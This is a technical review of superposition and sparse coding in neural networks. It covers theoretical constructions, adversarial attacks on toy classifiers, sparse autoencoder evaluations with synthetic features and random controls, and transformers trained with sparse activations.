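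The table also shows that a low average error rate doesn't mean most inputs are free of errors. With 20 active features, the cut-off classifies 99.98 per cent of the absent features correctly, yet it makes mistakes on almost every input. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) makes the same point about computation in superposition, where a layer can have an expected error fraction below $10^{-21}$ and still fail on most inputs if it computes enough things at once.

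A cut-off is not the best possible decoder either. Shi and colleagues compare how many dimensions different readouts need. To read every combination of $k$ active features accurately, a single linear map needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly in proportion to $k^2$. Given suitable directions, an iterative search such as basis pursuit needs a number proportional to $k\log(n/k)$, so it could handle many more active features in the same space, but a transformer layer does not run such a search.

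### Clearing noise with fewer neurons than features

The example applies 100,000 separate cut-offs, one per feature. An SAE can do this because it has a unit for every latent. A transformer layer in superposition has fewer neurons than features, so each neuron has to remove interference from many features. Two theoretical papers show that this is possible.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers a layer that must compute the logical AND of every pair of $n$ yes-or-no features. The layer could use one neuron per pair, $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1)$, which is 1 only when both features are active. The paper's design instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a bias of −1, so that it fires when any two features in its subset are active. The readout for a pair averages all neurons connected to both features.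 Other active features may activate a few of these neurons, but averaging dilutes their effect. The threshold is applied before the averaging, as it was for a rare, strong feature in a long text.

If each of $n$ features has its own input coordinate, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of $\log n$, divided by the square of the permitted error. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. Both results describe growth at very large $n$. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, the logarithmic factor in the first result is about 25 billion. A permitted error of 0.1 multiplies that by 100, giving about 2.5 trillion neurons, ignoring constants, compared with 500 billion for the obvious design.

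A deep network repeats such steps, and small errors could grow at each one. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert error-correction layers. Such a layer reads every feature and writes it as +1 or −1 on a small random set of neurons, so each neuron should hold a whole number plus some noise. It then rounds. The building block is

$$3\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z - \tfrac13) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - \tfrac23)\big)$$

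which is 0 for $z$ up to 1/3 and 1 from 2/3 upwards. Shifted copies of it add up to a staircase with flat steps at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A neuron at 1.2 goes to exactly 1, so noise of less than a third disappears without any shrinkage. This works because the features are either present or absent. A feature with meaningful values in between would lose them.

The rounding fails if the noise exceeds a third, or if three or more active features share a neuron and push its value past the end of the staircase. The proof assumes that the number of active features is below the cube root of the number of neurons, so fewer than ten for 1,000 neurons. A network of width $m$ that alternates AND layers with correction layers can then imitate a logical circuit of width about $m^{1.5}$, for all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues call the argument for this last result a proof sketch.

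Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, get exact answers under the stricter assumption that at most two inputs are active. They assign each feature a small random set of neurons and estimate its value by averaging over that set. An active feature has an estimate of 1, while an inactive one has a small estimate caused by accidental overlaps. The network has too few neurons to threshold these estimates individually, so it first combines them into the encoding for the next step and then thresholds the encoded values. Two ReLU operations turn any neuron value below 1/4 into exactly 0 and any above 3/4 into exactly 1. This leaves no error, so any number of these steps can be chained.

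They also prove a lower bound by counting. There are $n!$ ways to order $n$ outputs, so a network whose weights can be set for any of these orders needs about $n\log n$ bits of weights. With square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, that requires at least on the order of $\sqrt{n\log n}$ neurons. Their construction comes close, with $\sqrt{n}\log n$. Equivalently, $m$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ features, which is about 100,000 for 1,000 neurons if constants are ignored. Storing features without computing anything takes far fewer neurons, since the number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues add that the bound applies to a network design that must be able to compute every function in a family, so one particular function may need fewer neurons.

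Sparsity is the main restriction in both papers. In Hänni and colleagues' circuit result, the required width grows with the square of the number of active features. Adler and Shavit can extend their method to $v$ active features, but this multiplies the width by about $v2^v$ times a logarithmic factor. For ten active features, $v2^v$ is about 10,000.

### Attacks that exploit interference

These calculations mostly assume that the active features are a random selection. A code can be very reliable under that assumption and still be easy to fool for an adversary who chooses which features are active. In the 1,000-dimension example, each absent feature has a few others that overlap with it by about 0.13, and activating the four that overlap most is enough to push its readout past 0.5.

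In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. The attacks could change the input by up to a tenth of its average size. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of superposition in a small classifier. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When they fixed the bottleneck's width and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily.

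Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial training, which mixes deliberately altered inputs into the training data, reduced the number of features per dimension in their toy models. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, investigated why, using networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Training gave equal weight to clean and attacked inputs, and each attack could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input size. At all four sparsity levels tested, with features inactive between 78 and 90 per cent of the time, the adversarially trained network dropped more features than the ordinary one.

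To find out which features the adversarially trained network dropped, Elimadi made 30 features strong, multiplying their values by 6, and 70 weak, multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels. The proposed explanation is that an attack can easily overwrite a weak feature, so representing it adds to the loss, and that having fewer features left reduces superposition.

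The design makes this result rather likely, because an attack could change an input by a total of about 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attack could therefore erase or fake any weak feature completely. Still, the experiment shows that the network lost real information when it became robust in this setting. Adversarial training acted like a cut-off applied to whole features, and it removed 70 features that the network was supposed to reconstruct.

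In larger networks the pattern is less regular. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska et al., 2025) estimated the number of features in image classifiers from the activity of SAE latents. Adversarial training lowered this number when the task was hard for the network's size, but could raise it when the network had spare capacity. Making a network more robust therefore does not always reduce its number of features, though the estimate depends on how well SAE latents match features.

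### From constructions to trained networks

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them or that later layers use what the layer computes. Shi and colleagues treat existence, training and use as separate questions. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already represents the AND of every pair of features, in the sense that a suitable linear readout can recover it. A probe that finds such a combination in a language model may therefore have found something that the model never uses.

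Small trained networks give some support to the theory, but the result depends on the training objective. In one series of experiments, a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. An early version seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, but a later analysis traced the advantage to an unintended linear term in the task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed that term in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. A network trained on squared error then handled half the features and ignored the others, while one trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, handled all 100.

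In that second network, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron was used by 10 to 12 features, much like the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. Here too, filtering shrank the outputs, to about 0.81 of the correct slope. The network had only one layer, so it had no separate error correction. It is not known whether deeper trained networks develop correction layers.

For language models, the evidence is indirect. Earlier experiments on GPT-2 small found plateaus, regions around an activation where small changes barely affect the model's output. Rounding would produce plateaus, but Hänni and colleagues call this only weak evidence. A model could also have plateaus because it is insensitive to small changes in general, whereas a mechanism that removes interference has to treat feature directions differently from other directions.

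*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tests for such correction by disturbing activations and fitting the model's response with an exponent $p$. If $p$ is 2, the response cannot single out more directions than the activation has dimensions. Superposition represents more features than that, so feature-specific correction requires a $p$ above 2. As $p$ grows, the response depends more on the largest feature in the disturbance and less on the small overlaps with others. The study reports evidence for feature-specific correction, but this kind of response does not identify the neurons or thresholds that produce it.

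The sparsity assumption is just as uncertain. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. In the 1,000-dimension example, a threshold that works almost perfectly with ten active features is nearly useless with 100, so predicting how well thresholding works in a language model requires knowing how many of its features are active at once. Counting an SAE's active latents does not reliably give this number, because the count depends largely on the training settings and the latents may not match the model's own features.

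## Tests of sparse coding with known features and random controls

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so researchers can't directly check whether an SAE has kept the right ones. They can check this on artificial activations built from directions they chose themselves. They can also replace part of an SAE, or the language model whose activations it encodes, with random numbers and measure how far the scores fall.

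### Making the data and scoring the result

A synthetic test starts with random unit vectors as the true features, more of them than there are dimensions. Each artificial activation is a weighted sum of a few of these features, and the SAE receives only the sums. After training, the experimenter finds the latent with the highest cosine similarity to each true feature. A feature counts as recovered if the similarity reaches a cut-off, often 0.8 or 0.9.

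If the cosine cut-off for a match is too low, one latent can count as recovering two features. When two true features have a cosine of $\rho$, a latent exactly halfway between them has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with each, so at a cut-off of 0.8 it counts as recovering both whenever $\rho$ is at least 0.28. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by accepting a latent only if its angle to the feature is at most a third of the smallest angle between any two features, which prevents any latent from matching two features.

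The recovery rate also measures only whether an SAE learns the correct directions. An SAE could learn all of them and still give the wrong code for a particular activation.

### When the sparsity budget is wrong

The 2025 experiment was fairly easy, with 4,096 features in 128 dimensions and three features in every activation. Both a TopK SAE and a new method called Group Bias Adaptation (GBA) recovered nearly all the features. In a later version of the paper, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of active features, using 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half of the activations were sums of three random features and half were sums of 20, all rescaled to length 1. Each feature appeared in about 9 per cent of activations. The SAEs had 8,192 latents.

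| Method | Recovered at cosine 0.9 | Recovered at cosine 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GBA, target frequencies 0.1% to 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GBA, target frequencies 0.1% to 1% | 3.9% | 38.3% |
| TopK, K = 20 | 98.4% | 100% |
| TopK, K = 30 | 24.2% | 98.4% |
| TopK, K = 50 | 23.4% | 94.5% |

Despite the fall from 98.4 to 23.4 per cent, the column for 0.8 shows that most features still had a latent pointing in roughly their direction. A small example shows how a budget that is too large could cause this. Suppose the only active feature is (1, 0), and the SAE has two latents 30 degrees to either side of it, at (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Adding 0.58 of each reconstructs the feature with no error, so training does not move either latent closer to it. Each latent has a cosine of 0.87 with the feature, so it counts as a match at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. A penalty on the sum of the latents'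 activations would favour a single latent aligned with the feature, but TopK has no such penalty.

Chen and colleagues describe 20, 30 and 50 as reasonable guesses at the average number of active features. The true average is 11.5, so all three values of K were too large on average, and the experiment does not show what happens when K is too small. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) addresses the general problem that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features.

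Suppose an SAE has two latents but a budget of only one active latent per activation, which is too small for the data. The data contain two features at right angles, *a* and *b*, which occur together in 80 per cent of activations and each alone in 10 per cent. If the latents match the features, the SAE loses one feature from every joint activation, and the average squared error is 0.8. If one latent points at *a* and the other points halfway between *a* and *b*, the SAE reconstructs everything exactly except *b* alone, and the average error falls to 0.05. The better-scoring SAE therefore has no latent for *b*, and it encodes *b* alone as if it were a weak case of both features together.

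GBA controls how often each latent is active, and sets no limit on the number active at once. It divides the latents into groups with target frequencies that fall by a constant factor, in this experiment roughly halving from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If a latent is active more often than its target, the algorithm lowers its bias, which works like raising a threshold. If it is almost never active, the algorithm raises the bias. According to the paper's theory, a latent can learn a feature of frequency $f$ if its own frequency $p$ satisfies, up to logarithmic factors,

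$$f \;\lesssim\; p \;\lesssim\; \min(\sqrt{f},\, d f)$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With $f$ at 0.09, that means a target between about 9 and 30 per cent. The wide range of targets includes this band. The narrow range stops at 1 per cent, so a latent could respond to at most about a ninth of its feature's appearances, and recovery at the stricter cut-off fell to 3.9 per cent. GBA therefore replaces a guess about the number of active features with a guess about their frequencies, although a wide range makes the second guess much safer.

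The proof assumes random feature directions and randomly chosen active features, and the number of latents it requires grows exponentially with the number of features active at once. Results were far less consistent on a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on which Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with 66,000 latents from six random starting points. Only 0.37 per cent of GBA's latents had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 0.32 per cent for TopK. Many latents may have been surplus and rarely active, but even among the tenth of GBA's latents with the highest peak activations, only 3.7 per cent had such a counterpart.

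### Good reconstruction without the right features

SAEs can also fail to recover the true features when their average L0 is set correctly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them at a cut-off of 0.8. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which train nested dictionaries of increasing size) also recovered almost none. These three designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations.

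In a more realistic version, some features appeared in 6 per cent of activations and others in only three per million. Each of the four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. An SAE can ignore a rare feature because doing so adds little to the average error.

An SAE can explain so much with the wrong directions because it has 3,200 to choose from in 100 dimensions, and at least one usually points roughly the same way as any given vector. Suppose a completely random dictionary is divided into 20 groups of 160, and a simple search takes from each group in turn the direction that best matches what is still unexplained. The best of 160 random directions has a cosine of about 0.26 with any given vector, so each step removes about 7 per cent of the remaining squared length.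 After 20 steps, 23 per cent is left. A random dictionary with no true features can thus explain about 77 per cent of the variance, more than the trained SAEs did.

Interference between features was also strong in this setting. By the formula from the previous section, 20 active features in 100 dimensions give interference with a standard deviation of 0.45, nearly half the strength of a typical feature, so no single cut-off could separate true features from false ones on one activation. TopK's success in the first version shows that training can still find the directions by combining evidence from many activations. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this success to TopK's hard limit, which allows fewer alternative solutions, but on a real model TopK had no similar advantage over random controls.

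Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They derived a closed-form solution for an idealised SAE and found that it generally fails to recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. In slides on this work, Zhang, Wang and Wang identify two failures, in which features shrink or vanish. They propose weighting the parts of the reconstruction differently to favour the true features.

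### Absorption

In all these tests, each feature is active independently of the others. The 2025 theorem on when features are identifiable even requires that any two features rarely occur together. Real features often do occur together. For example, every mention of a dog is also a mention of an animal.

Suppose "animal" is the direction (1, 0) and "dog" adds (0, 1). A cat then has the activation (1, 0) and a dog has (1, 1). If the two latents match the two features, a dog activates both with strength 1, so the sum of the latents is 2. Suppose instead that the second latent points along (1, 1). It can represent a dog on its own with strength 1.41, and the encoder can learn to switch the animal latent off whenever "dog" is present. The reconstruction is still perfect, the penalty is smaller, and a dog activates one latent instead of two, so this code is better by every measure used in training.

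This is absorption, which Chanin and co-authors described in 2024. The dog latent now also encodes the general property "animal", and the animal latent means "animal, except dogs". The full code still contains the information that a dog is an animal, but a reader who looks only at the animal latent misses it. In a text with four mentions of dogs and one of a cat, the animal latent averages 0.2 instead of 1. Deleting the dog latent as irrelevant would also delete the information that those four mentions were about animals.

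The example suggests that absorption should be worse in sparser codes. Absorption scores in the 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues mostly fit this. The scores come from a spelling task in which the general features are the first letters of words, and a lower score means less absorption. All the SAEs used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Design | 125–175 active latents | 305–469 active latents | 605–835 active latents |
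|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | 0.353 | 0.136 | 0.087 |
| Gated | 0.266 | 0.070 | 0.035 |
| TopK | 0.084 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| JumpReLU | 0.082 | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| BatchTopK | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.072 |
| Matryoshka | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| GBA | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Sparsity therefore does not make absorption inevitable. Matryoshka SAEs reduce it by requiring a small dictionary to reconstruct activations by itself, so general latents must be active even where a more specific one is available. But a low absorption score does not show that a code has captured every feature. GBA's sparsest SAE had the lowest absorption score in the table but did by far the worst on a test of removing spurious correlations. Chen and colleagues suspect that too many of its latents had very low target frequencies and failed to capture the features this test needs.

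### Hedging

Absorption requires an available latent for the specific feature. With too few latents, correlated features can merge instead. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied an SAE with one latent and two features, where the child feature never occurs without the parent. The squared error has one minimum, where the latent's direction lies between the parent alone and the sum of parent and child.

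With the same two directions as before, suppose the parent occurs alone half of the time, giving (1, 0), and with the child the other half, giving (1, 1). A latent that matches the parent exactly has an average squared error of 0.5, because it misses the child. The best single direction is (0.85, 0.53), with an error of 0.19. Squared error penalizes one large mistake more than several small ones, so the error is lower for a latent that represents both features poorly than for one that matches the parent exactly.

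One latent is active every time, but the reconstructions are wrong. When the parent occurs alone, the reconstruction is (0.72, 0.45), which includes a child that isn't there. When both occur, it is (1.17, 0.72), with too much parent and too little child. Averaging does not remove these errors because they are the same every time. An average over texts containing only the parent would still show the child at 0.45.

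In these toy experiments, an SAE with enough latents for all the features learned the correct directions despite the correlation. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help with negatively correlated features, because the distortion is a negative encoder weight, which adds no active latents. Language models probably have many more features than any SAE has latents, so some hedging seems likely in practice.

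### What one pass of the encoder misses

In the earlier example with three evenly spaced directions, a one-pass encoder computed the wrong code from a correct dictionary. No choice of encoder weights can prevent this for those directions. Suppose the encoder estimates the strength of feature 1 as $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$. When feature 1 is present with strength 1, the estimate should be 1 whether or not feature 2 is also present. So $w$ must have a dot product of zero with the second direction and, by the same reasoning, with the third. But the three directions sum to zero, so the first is minus the sum of the other two, and its dot product with $w$ must also be zero. The estimate then does not depend on feature 1.

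An iterative search recovers the right code from the same activations, so the one-pass encoder is what loses the information. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt proved a general result of this kind in 2024. Sun and colleagues later addressed the gap between one-pass encoding and iterative search on Gemma-2-2B, using a 200-step search as the reference.

However, a better search only finds the best sparse code for a given dictionary. If that dictionary contains absorbed or merged features, the code will contain them too. A better search also doesn't resolve Bricken and colleagues' worry about features that the language model cannot use itself.

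### Random models and random SAEs

On real activations, researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores, such as how well a description predicts a latent's activity. A control with random components tests how much of such a score requires learning. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the aggregate scores in several settings were similar to those for trained transformers. A high score therefore does not establish that an SAE has found anything the model learned. The scores can be similar because the residual stream of a random transformer still contains the initial vector of each token, so a latent can respond to a particular word and get a sensible description.

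Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse and kept the trained language model while fixing parts of the SAE at random values. In a frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and only the encoder learns. In a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random projection of the activation, and training sets only its threshold and its output direction. In a soft-frozen decoder, the directions may move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active on average:

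| SAE | Explained variance | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The editing test replaces latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris. Descriptions generated by a language model predicted the activity of soft-frozen latents with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for the fully trained SAE.

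The results in Korznikov and colleagues are more mixed than their conclusion that the controls match trained SAEs. In significance tests over three layers, the fully trained SAEs were better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probes on one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per SAE, the tests could easily have missed smaller differences.

The soft-frozen control performs best and is also the least random. Its latents must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, which allows a learned part of length up to 0.6. If that part pointed straight at a feature, the latent would have a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature, whereas the best match among 73,728 random directions in this space would be only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate correctly that a soft-frozen latent has essentially no chance of reaching a cosine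 of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but this does not rule out a partial match. When they raised the required cosine to 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.69 and the one-latent probe score fell only to 0.64.

The frozen encoder is the cleaner test of whether latents need to learn what to respond to. Guessing would score 0.5 on the probe. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above that, and random projections scored 0.14 above it. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so a single latent that tracks sentiment, for example, is weak evidence that the SAE has isolated sentiment.

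Korznikov and colleagues consider the objection that groups of latents matter more than single ones. In response, they point to probes that use five latents, where the best control was still within 3 to 8 per cent of the trained SAE. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a reusable set of features can help people explore a model even when it offers no advantage on a task chosen in advance.

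### Sets of latents that change with context

If active latents were a list of the properties present, adding a property should activate more latents and keep the existing ones active. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) first tested this on artificial activations made from 70 known features. In sufficiently wide SAEs, the latents active for two features together were close to the union of those active for each alone.

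Real text gave a different result. Bolik and colleagues put nouns into the sentence "This is a ..." and added up to five compatible adjectives, such as a colour or a size, in 200 sequences. They then compared which latents were active on the noun. Between 20 and 60 per cent of the latents that were active for the plain noun typically disappeared, and more disappeared as they added adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so its sparse code should keep the latents for the plain noun. A TopK SAE cannot pass this test even in principle, because each new latent pushes out an old one.

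Absorption, in which a latent for yellow shovels would replace the one for shovels, seems unlikely to explain such losses, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to resist absorption, showed broadly the same pattern. Bolik and colleagues also judge interference too weak to account for the size of the effect. In the main model they studied, about 80 per cent of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers were close to their threshold on the noun, and few were strongly negative. In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of lost latents had been active earlier in the network, so the model may already have used the information by then.

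Some of the change may also come from the model's own activations rather than the SAE, because each adjective moves the noun one position later and attention mixes the adjective into the noun's activation. The set of active latents is unstable, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of that instability comes from the model's activations. Either source has a similar effect on aggregation. Two texts about shovels can activate noticeably different latents because one includes an adjective, and averaging their codes then spreads what they share over more latents, each of them weaker. When Bolik and colleagues used the overlap between latent sets to group words into categories such as birds, the best result was below the best result for dense vectors in many of the settings they tried.

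## Transformers trained with sparse activations or sparse attention

An SAE adds a sparse code to a network that already works without one. A transformer can also be trained with sparse activations from the start, so that its weights adapt to having some activations set to zero. Researchers can then compare its performance with that of a dense network trained on the same task, without knowing the true features. But applying a threshold during training also changes what a network learns, so a sparse network can score higher without removing any noise.

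### Sparsity without a penalty

Much of this research starts from *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023), which examined T5, a model that fills gaps in text, and ViT, which classifies images. Both had ReLU neurons and no penalty or limit on activity. With random initial weights, about half of the neurons in an MLP block are active on any token. After training, an average of 3.0 per cent were active in T5 and 6.3 per cent in ViT. Dead neurons do not explain the drop. In T5's first layer, every neuron was active on some tokens, but 93.5 per cent were active less than a tenth of the time.

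Sparse activations are not evidence that a network has found the few features present in each input or separated signal from noise, since a network trained on pure noise has them too. As controls, Li and colleagues trained ViT on real images with random labels, and separately on images made of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons in each layer were active. They then combined random images with random labels and never repeated an example, so that the network had nothing to learn or memorise. The middle layers became denser, with up to about 20 per cent of their neurons active, but this was still far below half.

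The proposed explanation lies in the first steps of training. Suppose a layer's output is $\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ holds its random output weights, and the target is $t$. The derivative of half the squared error with respect to $a_i$ is

$$v_i \cdot \Big(\sum_j a_j v_j - t\Big)$$

When we average the gradient over the random weights, every term vanishes except $a_i\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_i\rVert^2$, which is positive for an active neuron. Gradient descent therefore lowers the activations of active neurons on average, whatever the data. This removes a kind of noise, because a neuron with random output weights adds a random vector to the output, but that noise comes from the network's initialisation. The argument holds only at the start of training, because the output weights soon depend on the targets.

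### Keeping the largest 128 neurons

Li and colleagues then made the sparsity stricter by adding a top-k step to every MLP block:

$$f(x) = V\,\mathrm{Top}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(K^\top x)\big)$$

The columns of $K$ and $V$ are the neurons' input and output weights. ViT has 3,072 neurons per block, of which about 190 would be active on average without a limit, so a $k$ of 128 removes a substantial share of them. The two versions had the same training settings and compare as follows on ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes:

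| Measure | Ordinary ViT | ViT with top-128 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean data | 74.85% | 74.83% |
| Accuracy, 40% of training labels random | 59.44% | 62.13% |
| Accuracy, 80% of training labels random | 25.35% | 30.80% |
| Accuracy, Gaussian noise in test images | 39.54% | 42.29% |
| Accuracy, impulse noise in test images | 37.37% | 40.07% |
| Accuracy, shot noise in test images | 38.56% | 40.68% |
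| Calibration error | 8.42% | 7.48% |

Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence in its answers and how often they are right. The threshold made no difference on clean data.

The largest gain, with 80 per cent random labels, looks like regularisation, meaning a restriction that keeps a network from memorising chance details of its training data. The training images were clean, so their activations contained no extra noise for a threshold to remove. After about 45,000 training steps, the ordinary ViT kept improving on its training set but became less accurate on new images, while the top-128 version kept improving on new images until training ended. A fair control would be the ordinary ViT stopped at its best point, or a dense ViT with a narrower hidden layer. If either closed the gap, the benefit would come from shorter training or limited capacity rather than from sparse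 activations themselves. The better calibration may have the same cause, since overconfidence also grew late in training.

Noisy test images are a better candidate for noise removal. Unlike a garbled word, pixel noise spreads thinly over many directions, so it should cause many weak activations and few strong ones. Top-k removes the weak ones. However, a network that has memorised less may also cope better with noisy images, so accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A more direct test would pass each image through the trained network with and without noise, and measure how much of the resulting change is in neurons that the threshold sets to zero. Another test would remove the threshold from the trained network at test time, but later layers might then fail only because they had never received so many active neurons.

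These gains come from experiments on images. On ordinary text, Li and colleagues found that T5 with a $k$ of 64 filled gaps almost as accurately as the unrestricted model. This tests whether sparsity does harm, and most later work on language models tests the same thing because it aims to save computation.

A 2020 paper reported that top-k activations made image classifiers robust to adversarial examples. Tramèr and others showed the same year that the sparsity had only hidden the gradients that standard attacks follow, and that other attacks still worked.

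### Training on noise makes a network sparse

Adding noise to a network's inputs during training can also make its activations sparse. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) tested this without any penalty on activity. Its main network was an autoencoder with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons, trained to reproduce a clean image, or a 256-number summary of one, from a version with Gaussian noise added. The more noise the inputs contained, the fewer neurons were active.

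A ReLU blocks noise when it is off and passes it on when it is on. Let $z$ be a neuron's input without noise, and $s$ the standard deviation of the noise that reaches it. If $z$ is $2s$ below zero, the noise rarely lifts the neuron above zero, and the mean squared error in its output is about $0.006s^2$. At $z = 0$ the error is $0.5s^2$. If $z$ is $2s$ above zero, nearly all the noise gets through and the error is $0.96s^2$. A neuron therefore adds the least error when its input is well below zero, and should switch on only when its contribution to the reconstruction outweighs the noise it passes on.

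Noise also raises the average output near the threshold, because the ReLU cuts off the negative half of the noise but keeps the positive half. The average is too high by $0.4s$ at $z = 0$, but by only $0.008s$ when $z$ is $2s$ away on either side. Training therefore favours neurons that switch from clearly off to clearly on. A weight pattern that responds strongly to something distinctive in the data helps with this, but larger input weights do not, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal. Two neurons with similar input weights also receive similar noise, so their errors add up when both are on, which pushes neurons to specialise in different features.

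The trained networks matched these predictions. Their biases became negative, and more so with stronger noise, and a similar number of neurons was active for every input. Many neurons in the networks trained on pixels responded to small edges or spots, like the patterns that Olshausen and Field obtained with an explicit penalty. When Bricken and colleagues made all the neurons share a single bias, sparsity and performance barely changed. Noise does not always lead to this sparse solution. On the easier of the two datasets, plain gradient descent with a low learning rate and large batches found a network with about half its neurons active.

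Training with noise made small language models sparser but did not measurably improve them. Bricken and colleagues trained three-layer GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text, adding noise before each MLP block and removing it after 200,000 steps. At one of the higher noise levels, the share of active neurons fell from 17 to 6 per cent in the first layer, from 18 to 2 per cent in the second and from 30 to 13 per cent in the third. The models stayed sparse after the noise was removed, and they predicted text about as well as a model trained without noise. Only the highest noise level harmed performance. The accuracy of an image classifier with one hidden layer rose slightly, from 93.4 to 94.3 per cent, while that of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, fell from 82 to about 62 per cent and did not recover when the noise stopped.

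These experiments show that thresholding is a good response to random noise, because it emerges in training without being explicitly required. The noise was independent of the data and equally strong in all directions, as in Donoho's theorems. Interference between features lacks both properties, as does irrelevant content.

### Sparse neurons in a modern language model

Most recent language models have replaced ReLU with smoother activation functions that rarely give exact zeros, so they have largely lost the natural sparsity seen in T5. In *Spark Transformer*, You, Wu and colleagues (2025) restored it in a version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 that they trained from scratch on the original model's data.

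The Spark Transformer uses statistical top-k, because sorting is slow on the chips used for training. For a vector $x$ of $d$ values, the cut-off is

$$\theta = \mathrm{mean}(x) + \mathrm{std}(x)\; Q\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)$$

where $Q$ gives the point below which a stated fraction of a standard normal distribution lies. Each block has 13,824 neurons and keeps about 1,106 of them, or 8 per cent. Since 92 per cent of a normal distribution lies below 1.41, the cut-off is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean. The method then applies one-sided soft thresholding at $\theta$. Shrinkage matters less here than in an estimate of a true value, because the network can learn larger weights to compensate.

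The statistical top-k formula resembles the universal threshold, but the amount of computation to be saved determines its cut-off, regardless of the amount of noise. For 13,824 values of pure noise, the universal threshold is 4.37 standard deviations and usually lets nothing through. Statistical top-k lets 8 per cent through, as it did at the start of training, when the weights were random. You et al. also found that the values stayed close to a normal distribution after training, so there was no visible gap between a few strong signals and a mass of weak noise.

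To save more computation, the Spark Transformer splits each input vector in two. The network uses one part, with 1,024 of the 2,304 dimensions, to determine which neurons are active, then processes the other part only for those neurons. Attention works similarly, and each token attends to at most 256 others. On the benchmarks from the original Gemma-2 report, the sparse model scored 0.9 per cent lower than the dense one and used 2.5 times less computation per token.

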